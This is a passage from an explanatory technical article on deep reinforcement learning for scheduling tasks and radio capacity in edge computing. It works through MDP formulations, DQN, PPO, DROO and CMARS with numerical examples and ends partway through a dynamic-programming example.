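# Deep reinforcement learning for resource scheduling at the network edge: limits on generalisation and safety

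## Edge computing, scheduling decisions and reinforcement learning

Edge computing means placing servers close to the phones, vehicles and sensors that use them, usually at or beside a mobile base station, instead of in a distant data centre. A phone can then send a heavy computation, such as finding a face in a video frame, to a machine a few hundred metres away and have the answer within tens of milliseconds. These machines are small and many devices share them, so a scheduler (a program that assigns work and capacity) must decide, many times a second, which task runs where and how much of the radio link each user gets. Since about 2018, many researchers have trained neural networks to make these decisions by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Getting a good score in the simulator where the program learned is easier than showing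 that it still works when conditions change, or guaranteeing anything about its mistakes.

### Devices, links and servers

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) defines multi-access edge computing (MEC) as a system that offers computing services and cloud capabilities at the edge of an access network, close to its users (*Multi-access Edge Computing (MEC); Terminology*, 2019). ETSI proposed the idea for mobile networks in 2014 as "mobile edge computing". In 2017 it changed "mobile" to "multi-access" to include other networks, and kept the abbreviation. *A comprehensive survey on reinforcement-learning-based computation offloading techniques in Edge Computing Systems* (Hortelano, de Miguel and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the content distribution networks of the late 1990s, which served web pages and video from machines near the viewers and later ran applications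 on them too. ETSI's *ISG MEC* page lists uses including connected vehicles, drones, gaming, video analytics and augmented reality.

Four parts of the system matter for scheduling. The device produces tasks and has a modest processor, often running on a battery. A radio link connects it to a base station, and the edge server sits at or near that station. The cloud is connected to the edge server by the wired network and has far more computing power, but it is much farther away. *A Survey on Mobile Edge Computing* (Mao, You and colleagues, 2017) places the edge server tens to hundreds of metres from the user and the cloud possibly in another country. It gives a latency below some tens of milliseconds for the edge and above 100 ms for the cloud, but it also cites experiments that measured 30 to 100 ms for the cloud, so the two ranges can overlap. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud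 Continuum* (Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru, 2026) still uses roughly the same figures.

Newcomers are most likely to underrate the radio link. Its capacity changes from moment to moment as signals bounce off buildings and walls, and users on the same frequencies interfere with one another. A base station has a limited number of resource blocks, the smallest units of radio capacity it can assign, so giving a block to one user leaves fewer for the others.

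The scheduler makes three kinds of decision. It chooses whether to run a task on the device or send it elsewhere, which is called offloading, and which edge server to use if several are in reach. It chooses how much processor time the task gets there. It also chooses how much radio capacity to give each user or each network slice, a share of the network that the operator reserves for one kind of service. All three affect whether the operator meets its service level agreement (SLA), the delay or rate it has promised for a class of traffic or tasks. A task that finishes later than promised violates the SLA.

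### One task, worked by hand

Mao and colleagues describe a task by its size in bits, its deadline, and the processor cycles it needs per bit. A 1 Mbit task that needs 1,000 cycles per bit requires one billion cycles in total, which takes 1 s on a phone with a 1 GHz processor.

If the phone offloads the task, the upload takes 0.05 s over a 20 Mbit/s link, and an edge server running at 10 GHz needs another 0.1 s to compute the answer. The total is 0.15 s, nearly seven times faster than the phone. This leaves out the time to send the result back, a common simplification that *Efficient Radio Resource Management for Wireless Cellular Networks with Mobile Edge Computing* (2017) justifies because most results are small compared with the input.

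The picture changes once other tasks are waiting. If the server works through its queue one task at a time and all tasks are alike, each task already there adds 0.1 s, and the delay of offloading with *q* tasks ahead is

0.15 + 0.1 × *q* seconds.

With eight tasks waiting, offloading takes 0.95 s, still slightly faster than running the task on the phone. With nine, it takes 1.05 s and is no longer faster.

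The other two decisions also affect this total time. If the link fades from 20 Mbit/s to about 1.1 Mbit/s, the upload alone takes 0.9 s and offloading loses its advantage even when the server is idle. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing Systems*, Tang and Wong (2020) assume that the server splits its processor equally among all devices that have work there. Under that assumption, with ten active devices, each gets 1 GHz and our task takes 1.05 s, the same as with nine tasks queued ahead of it.

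Energy matters as well as delay. In the standard model that Mao and colleagues give, the energy a phone uses on a task grows with the square of its clock speed, so doubling the speed halves the time and quadruples the energy.

### Why today's choice reaches into tomorrow

The rule so far is to offload a task when fewer than nine are in the queue. This is less simple than it looks, because each offloaded task joins the queue that the next task meets.

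Suppose eight tasks are waiting at the edge server and the phone has a new one, which would take 0.95 s if offloaded and 1 s on the phone. A cheap sensor may be about to offload a task of the same size, which would take 5 s on its own 0.2 GHz processor. The sensor's task takes 0.95 s if the phone keeps its task, but 1.05 s if the phone offloads, because nine tasks are then ahead of it. Offloading therefore saves the phone 0.05 s but delays the sensor's task by 0.1 s.

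Whether the phone should hold back depends on whether the sensor's task will come, which nobody knows at that moment. Let *p* be the probability that it arrives right behind the phone's, before the server has finished anything. Offloading then changes the expected total delay by −0.05 + 0.1 × *p* seconds, so the phone should offload when *p* is below 0.5 and keep its task when *p* is above 0.5. A scheduler that looks only at the present task gets this wrong whenever *p* is above 0.5. Real systems are more complicated, with many devices, several servers and arrival patterns that drift during the day. Tang and Wong also stress that a device that decides for itself does not know what the others have sent or are about to send.

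### The same problem as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning needs the problem in a fixed mathematical form, the Markov decision process. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook on reinforcement learning. On the example, its elements are these:

- The state is the information on which the decision rests: the number of tasks waiting at the edge server, and whether the new task belongs to the phone or the sensor.
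- The action is to run the task on the device or to offload it.
- The transition gives the probability of each next state. Offloading adds one task to the queue, the server removes the tasks it completes, and with probability *p* the next arrival is the sensor's.
- The reward is a number that follows each action. Here it is minus the delay in seconds, so offloading the phone's task with eight waiting earns −0.95.
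- The discount, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. A reward *k* steps further on counts γ to the power *k* times its face value.

The learner, called the agent, tries to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, where the next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. Its policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions.

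The discount factor γ affects whether the phone should offload its task. Offloading is worth −0.95 − γ*p* × 1.05 and keeping the task is worth −1 − γ*p* × 0.95, so offloading is better only when γ*p* is below 0.5. An agent with γ = 0, which the textbook calls "myopic", always offloads here. With γ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8, γ*p* is 0.72, and the better policy is to keep the task on the phone.

The state must include everything about the past that affects the future (the Markov property). A phone that cannot observe the server's queue lacks such a state. Tang and Wong compensate by giving each device a record of how busy every edge server was over the last several time slots, from which a neural network can estimate future load. Their state also includes the size of the task and the device's own queues. The action is to process the task locally or send it to a particular server. The cost is the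 delay, or a fixed penalty if the task passes its deadline and the system drops it.

### What the learning agent does, and why researchers chose it

When all the transition probabilities are known and the system is small, dynamic programming can compute the optimum, the best score that any policy can reach, without any learning. It works backwards from the last time step and records the best action in every state. A deep reinforcement learning agent does not need the probabilities. Its policy is a neural network that takes the numbers describing the state as inputs, and its outputs are used to choose an action. At first the choices are close to random. The agent acts, observes the reward and the next state, and adjusts the network so that choices which led to more reward over time become more likely. It repeats this for a few hundred thousand steps or many more. After training, each decision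 takes one pass through the network.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Edge*, give three reasons for preferring reinforcement learning to solving an optimisation problem at every step. Conditions at the edge change unpredictably, and an agent can learn from experience, whereas an optimiser needs a model. Decisions must be made within milliseconds, which is too fast for dynamic programming on a large system. Most of the allocation problems are also non-convex, so a solver can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Uddin, Zhang and Sakr (2025), in *Task Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make much the same case for vehicles, where discrete choices, such as which server to use, mix with continuous ones, such as how much power to use.

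The first reason seems the strongest. Optimising each step in isolation leads to the same short-sighted decisions as in the phone example, and optimising over the future requires arrival probabilities that an operator rarely has. The strength of the second reason depends on the size of the system. In the systems that Golla and colleagues study, each edge server holds up to eight queued tasks, so every extra server multiplies the number of possible queue states by nine. Yet they solved a system with five servers and 23.6 million states exactly in 3.4 s. With four servers, the exact solution took 0.26 s, while training a single agent took 73 s. Small systems with known probabilities therefore hardly need a neural network, but larger ones soon do. In the system of 50 devices and five edge servers that Tang and Wong simulate, the load record alone can take about 345 million values for each time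 slot it covers. Learning moves the hard search caused by non-convexity from the moment of decision to the training phase, where the network may also settle on a mediocre answer.

Even so, early results made the approach popular. Tang and Wong reported 86.4% to 95.4% fewer dropped tasks in simulation than with existing algorithms, and Hortelano and colleagues got 81 results when they searched one database for papers on learned offloading from 2020 and 2021. It was also clear from the start that an agent that learns by trial and error makes many bad decisions early on. Researchers therefore usually train it in a simulator, at least at first, but the simulator never exactly matches the network where the policy will run.

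### What generalisation and safety mean for a scheduler

A scheduler generalises if it keeps performing well when conditions differ from those it was trained on. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and examples include more users, larger tasks, a weaker radio channel or a new server. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use "zero-shot" only when the policy gets no further training and no data from the new setting. They separate this from a weaker sense of generalisation, which is coping with unfamiliar states of the same system. A policy can do well on every queue length of one server and still fail on another server. Hortelano and colleagues seem to mean the weaker sense when they write that neural networks let an agent handle situations it has not met before.

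In the worked example, suppose the policy has correctly learned to offload the phone's task whenever fewer than nine tasks are waiting. The edge server then slows from 10 to 5 GHz, perhaps because another service now uses half of it. Each task takes 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s, so offloading is slower than running the task on the phone once four tasks are waiting. The queue length does not reflect the slowdown, so the old policy still offloads with up to eight tasks waiting. At eight, the delay is 1.85 s, against 1 s on the phone.

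A common measure is the generalisation gap, which is performance in training conditions minus performance in new ones. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on it alone, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of zero. A scheduler's score under the new conditions should also be compared with a reference, ideally the optimum there or, failing that, a tuned rule. Such a rule is a simple hand-written policy, such as "offload below nine", with its threshold carefully set for the system.

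*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected reward while ensuring reasonable performance or respecting safety constraints, during learning, deployment or both. For an edge scheduler, these constraints are mostly of three kinds.

Mao and colleagues distinguish hard deadlines, which every task must meet, from soft ones, which a small share of tasks may overrun. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (October 2026) tests a learned scheduler that places neural-network computations on several accelerator chips. With the scheduler's run-time safeguard switched off, the policy met 99.8% of hard deadlines and 81.4% of soft ones. At the 99.8% rate, a machine that runs ten hard-deadline tasks a second would miss a deadline about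 every 50 seconds.

The second kind is overload. *Agile Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Task Scheduling in Edge Computing* (2025) treats a server as available only while its use of each resource stays below a set threshold. It also counts a user as served only if all of that user's tasks meet their deadlines, which is a stricter standard than an average over tasks.

A learned scheduler can also cause others to lose service. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in radio networks, includes limits on transmit power and interference, and restrictions on actions that could destabilise a live service. Some limits, such as those on power, apply at every step. Others apply to a total over a time window, such as accumulated SLA violations, and a constrained Markov decision process can express these by keeping an average cost under a limit. Ordinary training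 does not enforce either kind of limit by itself, and *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes standard algorithms as frequently breaking both service-quality and power limits. An agent that keeps exploring in a live network adds another risk, which Nagib and colleagues give as a reason for *SafeSlice* (2025), their method for dividing radio capacity among network slices.

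A policy can generalise well in reward and still be unsafe. The earlier example of the phone and the sensor, with eight tasks waiting, shows this if the sensor's task has a delay limit of 1 s. A policy trained where the sensor's task follows 20% of the time learns to offload the phone's task. When that policy is moved to a place where the sensor's task follows 80% of the time, its expected total delay per decision is 0.03 s above the minimum. A policy trained at 80% and moved to 20% is also 0.03 s above the minimum, so the two failures are equal in reward. But the first policy makes the sensor miss its limit in 80% of these cases, while the second never does.

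## How a learned scheduler is built and trained

The agent learns a rule like "offload the phone's task when fewer than nine are waiting" through many rounds of trial and error. Before training, the designer must choose what the agent can observe, which actions it can take and how to compute the reward.

### Observations, actions and rewards

The observation is usually a short list of numbers, such as queue lengths, task sizes and signal quality. In a mobile network, these measurements reach the scheduler late and already averaged. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, the agent therefore faces a partially observable problem in practice, meaning that it never sees the full state. The usual remedy is to feed past observations into a recurrent network, which reads them in order and updates a summary as it goes.

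Many agents in this field choose from a fixed list of actions, and their network has one output per action. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) lists four such agents, with between 6 and 30 actions each. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as transmit power, the network typically outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action. The list of actions grows exponentially when one agent decides for many devices at once. If each of *N* devices either offloads or does not, there are 2 to the power *N* combinations, or 1,048,576 for 20 devices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Computation Offloading in Wireless Powered Mobile-Edge Computing*, Huang, Bi and Zhang (2018) consider a network with one output per combination unusable at that size.

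The reward has to squeeze delay, energy and missed deadlines into one number. Yan, Bi and Zhang (2020), in *Offloading and Resource Allocation with General Task Graph in Mobile Edge Computing*, combine the first two in a weighted sum:

cost = β₁ × energy + β₂ × time

The weights β₁ and β₂ are positive and add up to 1, and the agent tries to keep the cost low. A user with a nearly empty battery would choose a larger β₁.

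The weights on delay and energy change the policy a good deal. Suppose the phone in the worked example uses 1 J to compute its task and 0.05 J to send it. When only delay counted, offloading was better with up to eight tasks waiting. With both weights at 0.5, the weighted cost of running the task on the phone is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the cost of offloading with *q* tasks ahead is 0.025 + 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.1 × *q*). Offloading is now better with up to 17 tasks waiting, although the user then waits 1.85 s for the answer. An energy weight of 0.1 lowers the limit to nine tasks. The weights are the designer's judgement of how many seconds of delay a joule is worth, and the trained policy follows that judgement.

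Tang and Wong apply a fixed penalty when a task misses its deadline and is dropped. This penalty has to exceed the longest delay that still meets the deadline. Their deadline is ten time slots, so a penalty of 8 would make finishing a task in nine slots count as worse than never finishing it. Other designs leave violations out of the reward and track them separately, with their own limit.

### Experience from a simulator

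The agent trains in a simulator, a program that tracks the queues, draws new tasks and channel conditions at random, and computes the penalty for each choice.

Tang and Wong simulate 50 devices and five edge servers in time slots of 0.1 s. In each slot, each device receives a new task with probability 0.3. Each task is 2 to 5 Mbit, needs 0.297 billion processor cycles per Mbit and has a deadline of 1 s. Each device runs at 2.5 GHz, each server runs at 41.8 GHz, and every link carries 14 Mbit/s.

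Under these settings, the average task needs about 1.04 billion cycles if all task sizes are equally likely. Each device then receives about 3.1 billion cycles of work per second but can process only 2.5 billion, so a device that never offloads falls behind. The servers together can process 209 billion cycles per second, which is enough for the roughly 156 billion that all 50 devices generate. The scheduler therefore mainly has to learn to keep devices from crowding onto the same server.

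To explore, Tang and Wong's agents pick a random action with a probability that starts at 1 and falls gradually to 0.01. Otherwise they take the action they currently estimate to be best.

### How DQN updates its network

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learns to predict how well each action will turn out. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses the best action every time after that. An agent that knew these values exactly could simply take the action with the highest one. DQN trains a neural network to approximate them. After taking action *a* in state *s*, the agent observes the reward *r* and the next state *s′*, and computes a target:

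y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

The maximum runs over all actions *a′* that are possible in the next state. As before, γ is the discount factor, and θ⁻ stands for the weights of an older copy of the network. Training then adjusts the current weights, θ, to make the squared error

(y − Q(s, a; θ))²

small on average over a batch of stored experiences.

When the phone has eight tasks waiting and γ = 0.9, offloading earns −0.95. If the sensor's task arrives next, the sensor's best choice is also to offload, for −1.05. If nothing follows after that, the target for the phone's action is −0.95 + 0.9 × (−1.05) = −1.895. If the sensor's task does not arrive, the target is −0.95. Minimising squared error pulls the prediction towards the average of the targets, so when the sensor's task follows 80% of the time, the network should learn about −1.71 for offloading. By the same arithmetic, it should learn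 about −1.68 for keeping the task on the phone, which is the better action. The agent is never given the 80% figure and never estimates it separately. The two values differ by only about 0.02, so a network whose predictions are off by a few hundredths can easily pick the wrong action.

This procedure converges to the correct Q-values when they are stored in a table, given enough exploration and a suitably shrinking step size. Neural networks lose that guarantee because adjusting the weights for one state also changes the predictions for other states, including those used in the target. DQN counters this with a replay memory and a target network. The replay memory stores past experiences, and training samples them at random so that a run of nearly identical situations does not dominate a batch. The target network is the older copy with weights θ⁻, which stays fixed for many updates and then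 copies the current weights.

Two refinements of DQN are common in edge scheduling. The maximum in the target favours overestimates. For example, if two actions are both worth −1.0 and the network predicts −0.9 and −1.1, the maximum is −0.9. Double DQN reduces this bias by using the current network to select the next action and the target network to estimate its value. A dueling network splits each prediction into the value of the state and the advantage of each action over the average action, which helps when many actions have similar results, as when all servers are idle.

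### How PPO updates its policy

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. It trains two networks. The actor outputs a probability for each action, and the critic predicts V(*s*), the discounted sum of rewards to expect from state *s* onwards. The simplest estimate of how good an action was is its advantage:

Â = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

A positive Â means that things went better than the critic predicted. PPO usually blends this one-step estimate with longer ones, which depend less on the critic but vary more from run to run. The actor's weights θ then change so as to increase

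L(θ) = average of min( ρ × Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â )

Here ρ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2.

Suppose the critic estimates the value of the state with eight waiting tasks as −1.9. The phone keeps its task and the sensor's task comes next, so Â = −1 + 0.9 × (−0.95) + 1.9 = 0.045. If the old policy kept the task with probability 0.5, raising this to 0.6 increases the objective, but the objective is flat beyond 0.6, so raising it further has no benefit. For an action with a negative advantage, the objective is flat once the probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. The minimum in the formula matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If a bad action has become more likely, the penalty keeps growing with ρ,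 so training can reverse the mistake.

Without a limit on how much each update changes the policy, a single noisy batch can alter it so much that its performance collapses, and the damaged policy then collects the next batch. PPO's updates are steady, but it needs more data than DQN because it must collect fresh experience with the current policy, while DQN can reuse old experience many times. However, PPO can handle continuous actions, whereas DQN needs a finite list of actions to choose from.

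After training, engineers usually remove the randomness. The policy then always takes its most probable action, as Zangooei, Weil and colleagues describe, so identical states get the same decision.

### An agent on every device

Tang and Wong give each device its own agent. The agent's inputs include the task's size, the device's own queues, the amount of the device's data that each server still has to process, and a history of recent server load. The history is a table with one row for each recent time slot and one column for each server, and each entry is the number of devices that had work at that server in that slot. Each server broadcasts its count at the end of every slot, which takes only a few bits.

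The load history goes into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that can retain information over many steps. The LSTM processes the table row by row, and its last output summarises where the load seems to be heading. Two ordinary layers combine this summary with the other inputs, and a dueling layer then outputs six predictions, one for running the task on the device and one for each server. In Tang and Wong's method, these are predicted costs, so the device takes the action with the lowest one. Training adjusts the LSTM's weights only to improve the cost predictions, so whatever the network captures about future load is a by-product.

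The cost of a decision is known only later, since a task can take up to ten slots. The device waits until the system has finished or dropped the task, then sends the whole record to a nearby edge server. That server keeps a replay memory and a pair of networks for the device, and trains the networks with the double DQN target. The device downloads the latest weights before its next decision. The device does no training itself, but each server has to maintain separate networks for every device it serves.

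In this design the network learns the entire offloading decision without an optimiser. Fixed rules cover the rest, including the order of each queue and the equal split of a server's processor. Tang and Wong keep the link speed constant to concentrate on server load, so their agents never encounter a fading channel.

Tang and Wong reported in 2020 that their agents settled after about 350 training episodes, dropped 2% of the tasks and finished the others in 0.52 s on average. They compared the agents with four alternatives: never offloading, offloading at random, a method based on game theory and a method that estimates server capacity from past observations. Judging by the reported reductions in dropped tasks, these four dropped very roughly 15% to 43%. The agents' average delay was 18.0% to 30.1% lower, but this average covers only the tasks that finished, so a method can improve it by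 dropping its slowest tasks. Tang and Wong note that under heavy load their agents may show a longer average delay than the alternatives because the agents drop fewer tasks. None of the four alternatives is an optimum or a tuned rule, such as sending each task to the server with the lowest recent load above some threshold, so the comparison does not show how much room for improvement was left.

### DROO: a network proposes and an optimiser scores

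Huang and colleagues give the neural network much less to do. Their method, deep reinforcement learning-based online offloading (DROO), schedules small wireless sensors powered by radio. In each time frame, an access point with an attached server first beams power to the sensors. Some sensors then take turns uploading their tasks, while the others compute locally. The aim is to process as many bits per second as possible, giving more weight to the more important sensors.

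The scheduler has to decide which sensors offload, and how to divide the frame between charging and the individual uploads. The yes-or-no part is hard, with over a billion combinations for 30 sensors. Once those answers are in place, dividing the frame is a convex problem, in which any solution better than its neighbours is also the best overall. A simple one-dimensional search solves it quickly. DROO uses the network for the yes-or-no part and the exact search for the time shares. Each frame runs as follows:

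1. The network receives the channel gains, which measure how well the radio signal passes between each sensor and the access point. It outputs one number between 0 and 1 per sensor, the relaxed offloading vector.
2. The scheduler rounds this vector in several ways to get candidate decisions. Suppose the output for four sensors is 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Rounding at 0.5 gives the candidate 0, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means offload. Further candidates use the outputs themselves as cut-offs, starting with the one closest to 0.5. The cut-off 0.4 gives 0, 1, 1, 1, the cut-off 0.7 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, and the cut-off 0.2 gives 1, 1, 1, 1.
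3. For each candidate, the search finds the best division of the frame and the resulting processing rate.
4. The scheduler carries out the candidate with the highest rate and stores it together with the channel gains.
5. Every ten frames, the network trains on a random batch of 128 stored pairs and learns to output the winning decisions.

The rounding preserves order, so a sensor with a higher output never stays local while one with a lower output offloads. This leaves at most *N* + 1 candidates for *N* sensors, instead of 2 to the power *N*. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which for each sensor is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the winning choice. If the winning choice was to offload, an output of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.92, and an output of 0.9 gives 0.11.

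The network never receives a correct answer from outside. It improves by learning to imitate the best of several candidates, which is usually a little better than its own first guess. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by showing that the network failed to converge when it had only one candidate per frame. In a system of ten sensors, the best candidate was among the first five in most frames after the first 5,000, so DROO reduces the number of candidates as it learns.

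DROO is reinforcement learning only in a restricted sense. A sensor uses up its harvested energy within the frame and nothing carries over to the next one, so there is no discount factor and no Q-value. The conflict between the phone and the sensor in the worked example, where one decision lengthens the queue for the next task, cannot arise in DROO. But the optimiser guarantees that every schedule DROO issues respects the frame's time limit, however poor the network's proposals are.

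In 2018, Huang and colleagues reported that DROO achieved over 99.5% of the processing rate of a near-optimal search method. With ten sensors, they could check all 1,024 combinations of yes-or-no choices, and DROO's average passed 98% of the true optimum after about 400 frames. With 20 and 30 sensors, they could compare it only with the search method. With 30 sensors, DROO took 0.059 s per frame on a desktop computer, including training. A method that relaxes the yes-or-no choices to fractions took 0.81 s, and the search took 3.8 s, too long for a 2 s frame.

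This is stronger evidence than beating random offloading, because the method was compared with the optimum or something close to it. But it covers only sensors that stood still, 2.5 to 5.2 m from the access point, and test channels drawn from the same random model as the training channels. Huang and colleagues expected the method to be harder to train if the devices moved.

Yan and colleagues applied the approach to an app made of several tasks, some of which need the output of others. The network takes the channel gains and the speed of the edge server as input and proposes sets of tasks to offload. An exact algorithm then finds the phone's best processor speed for each proposal and scores the proposal by a weighted sum of energy use and time. To reduce computation, they also tried limiting the proposals to plans in which the work moves to the server and back at most once. In simulation,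 the method came within 0.9% of the optimum in the best case. It needed about 1 s per decision, over ten times faster than the alternatives but still far too slow for the tasks in the worked example, which last a few tenths of a second.

### CMARS: dividing radio capacity among slices

Network slicing raises a different allocation problem, because the operator must divide a base station's resource blocks among several customers with different service level agreements. Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues proposed CMARS for this in their 2023 paper, *Flexible RAN Slicing in Open RAN with Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They designed it for O-RAN, a set of open specifications for radio networks in which outside programs can steer base stations.

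CMARS assigns one agent to each slice. At the start of every time window, the agents take turns in a random order, each choosing how many of the remaining blocks to take for its slice. In the version that Zangooei, Weil and colleagues analysed in 2026, an agent has 19 inputs, all scaled to between 0 and 1. They cover the slice's recent SLA violations, the average signal quality of its users, the free blocks, and summary figures on the other slices, such as their number of connected devices and their average traffic. The agent's neural network has two or three layers of 32 neurons and one output for each possible number of blocks, up to 15 or 30. The agent picks the number with the highest output. The two-layer network with 30 outputs has about 2,700 adjustable weights, which is small enough for formal tools to prove some of its properties.

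The agents learn only how many blocks each slice gets. In every time slot, a conventional proportional-fair scheduler then distributes those blocks among the slice's users, weighing each user's current signal quality against the service that user has already had. The second decision uses a conventional scheduler for speed, because it must be made much more often than the first. CMARS has no exact optimisation comparable to DROO's search, but it still keeps to the capacity limit because an agent can take only blocks that are still free.

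Reward and violations stay separate. An agent's reward depends on how fully the slices use the blocks they have:

reward = 0.8 × u + 1.2 × (average u of the other slices) − 1

where *u* is the share of a slice's allocated blocks that it actually uses. If an agent's slice uses 90% of its blocks and the others use 70% on average, the reward is 0.72 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.56. Taken alone, this formula would encourage agents to starve their slices, because a slice with too few blocks uses all of them. A separate cost works against that:

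cost = 0.4 × v + 0.6 × (sum of v over the other slices)

where *v* indicates whether a slice has violated its SLA. Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues explain that an agent's own slice carries the higher coefficient so that the agent can see the effect of its own actions. In the cost formula as printed, however, a violation in any other slice weighs more (0.6) than one in the agent's own (0.4). The training algorithm is a multi-agent form of PPO with an adjustable price on the cost, which rises while violations exceed their limit.

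Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues claimed in 2023 that, with many slices, CMARS improved SLA satisfaction by 50% over earlier reinforcement learning methods while using 9% more radio resources. When the number of slices varied, it had 8% fewer SLA violations and used 19% fewer resources. The results come from a simulation of a single cell with traffic in one direction, and the team had planned but not yet run a test on real O-RAN equipment.

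### One agent or many

A centralised scheduler has one agent that sees the whole system and decides for every user. It can weigh one user's gain against another's loss, which the phone and the sensor needed. But it has to collect everyone's data and choose from a very large number of actions. For example, there are about 850 million ways to divide at most 30 resource blocks among ten slices. CMARS replaces that single choice with ten successive choices of about 30 options each. Its ten agents run in the same program, so they exchange no messages over the network. Each decision takes less than a millisecond, though the total time still grows with the number of slices.

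Agents on separate devices also avoid the data collection, but they face a problem called non-stationarity. Suppose two phones with the 1 Mbit task of the worked example choose between edge servers A and B. A phone alone on a server gets its answer in 0.15 s. If both phones share a server's processor, each waits 0.25 s. Phone 1 learns while phone 2 favours B, so it observes 0.15 s at A and 0.25 s at B. Then phone 2, which is also learning, shifts to A, and the delays that phone 1 observes are reversed, although neither the servers nor the links have changed. If both phones notice that A has become slow, they may both move to B and share a server again.

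For phone 1, the transition probabilities of its Markov decision process have changed, because they depend on phone 2's behaviour. Q-learning assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of outcomes, which is no longer true. A replay memory can make the problem worse, because it keeps supplying experiences from when phone 2 behaved differently.

Tang and Wong's load history eases the problem by showing each device how load has shifted between servers. It cannot remove the problem, because several devices can read the same broadcast and choose the same lightly loaded server in the same slot. Their agents stabilised in simulation, which is encouraging but does not guarantee that they would do so under other loads or with more devices.

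A common approach is to train centrally and act locally. During training, a central critic receives the observations and actions of all agents, so it can account for changes in one agent's behaviour when it evaluates the others. In operation, only the actors run, and each uses its own observations. A related method, QMIX, trains a value function for the whole team that never falls when any single agent's value rises. Each agent can then pick its own best action, and together these form the best joint action according to the learned values.

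CMARS uses a global critic whose input stays the same length when a slice joins or leaves. The input contains the number of slices of each type and the minimum, maximum and average of their observations, rather than a list of every slice's observations. Slices of the same type share one policy, which also takes as input the service level bought for each slice. A new slice can therefore start with a trained policy, and each slice's experience improves the policy for others of its type. The agents choose in random order so that no slice always goes first.

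*SliceWise* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) uses several cooperating agents to decide which users to admit, which slice to put them in and how to divide the resources. It still uses the techniques in Tang and Wong, with an LSTM to follow traffic over time and dueling double DQN to learn action values. Wu and colleagues report substantially fewer delay violations and dropped packets, but as in 2020, the evidence comes from simulation.

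## What the reward asks for and how close agents come to the optimum

A learned scheduler can perform poorly for two reasons that may produce the same behaviour. The reward's best policy may differ from what the operator wants, or the agent may fail to find the best policy for a sound reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, produces both faults by changing the reward for ending an episode in a pit. At +20, ending in the pit is the best policy, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. At +5, a better policy existed, but the agent still went for the pit. The exercise's designers blamed the reward in both cases until they computed the best policy for each.

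An operator would fix a poorly chosen reward by rewriting it, and an agent that falls short of the optimum by training it better. Tang and Wong's comparison did not include an optimum, so it could not show which fault was present. The optimum for DROO covered only single time frames. Golla and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark uses systems that have queues and random events but are small enough to solve exactly.

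### Four systems and one cost

In each system, one task arrives per step for 200 steps, and the scheduler places it on an edge server or in the cloud. The smallest system has two identical edge servers, and each task is equally likely to be a critical task, with a latency limit of 50 ms, or an analytics task, with a limit of 90 ms. A server with an empty queue answers in 30 ms, and each waiting task adds 15 ms. A critical task can therefore meet its limit with at most one task ahead of it, and an analytics task with at most four. In each step, a busy server finishes a task with probability 0.6. Every five steps, other devices send one background task, which joins the shortest queue.

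On average 1.2 tasks arrive per step, and the two servers together can finish 1.2, so the edge has no spare capacity. Queues build up unless the scheduler sends some tasks to the cloud. In this system the cloud always answers too late, so sending a task there means giving it up to shorten the queues for the others.

In the three larger systems, servers differ in speed, background tasks arrive at random, and the cloud sometimes meets the looser limits. One has three servers and two classes, one has three servers and three classes, and the largest has four servers and three classes. The three classes have limits of 40, 70 and 110 ms, which the cloud meets with probability 0, 0.2 and 0.6 respectively.

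The operator gives each class a weight that says how costly a miss is. The weights are 10 and 2 with two classes, and 10, 4 and 1 with three. The score of a policy is its SLA cost per task:

J = sum over classes of p × e × v

Here *p* is the share of tasks in the class, *e* is the weight and *v* is the miss rate. In the smallest system, the cost is 5 times the critical miss rate plus the analytics miss rate. The optimal scheduler for that system misses 2.1% of critical tasks and 15.8% of analytics tasks, for a cost of 0.261.

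### Working backwards to the optimum

Dynamic programming finds this optimum step by step from the end. Write V_t(*s*) for the smallest total cost that any policy can expect over the remaining steps if the system is in state *s* at step *t*. Then

V_t(s) = min over a of [ g(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V_t+1(s′) ]

where g(*s*, *a*) is the expected cost of the placement itself (the weight of the task times its chance of missing), P gives the probability of each next state, and the cost after the last step is zero.

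In an example of the recursion that uses the smallest system's numbers, an analytics task arrives when both servers have two tasks waiting and no background task is due. The scheduler can serve the task in 60 ms or drop it for a penalty of 2.

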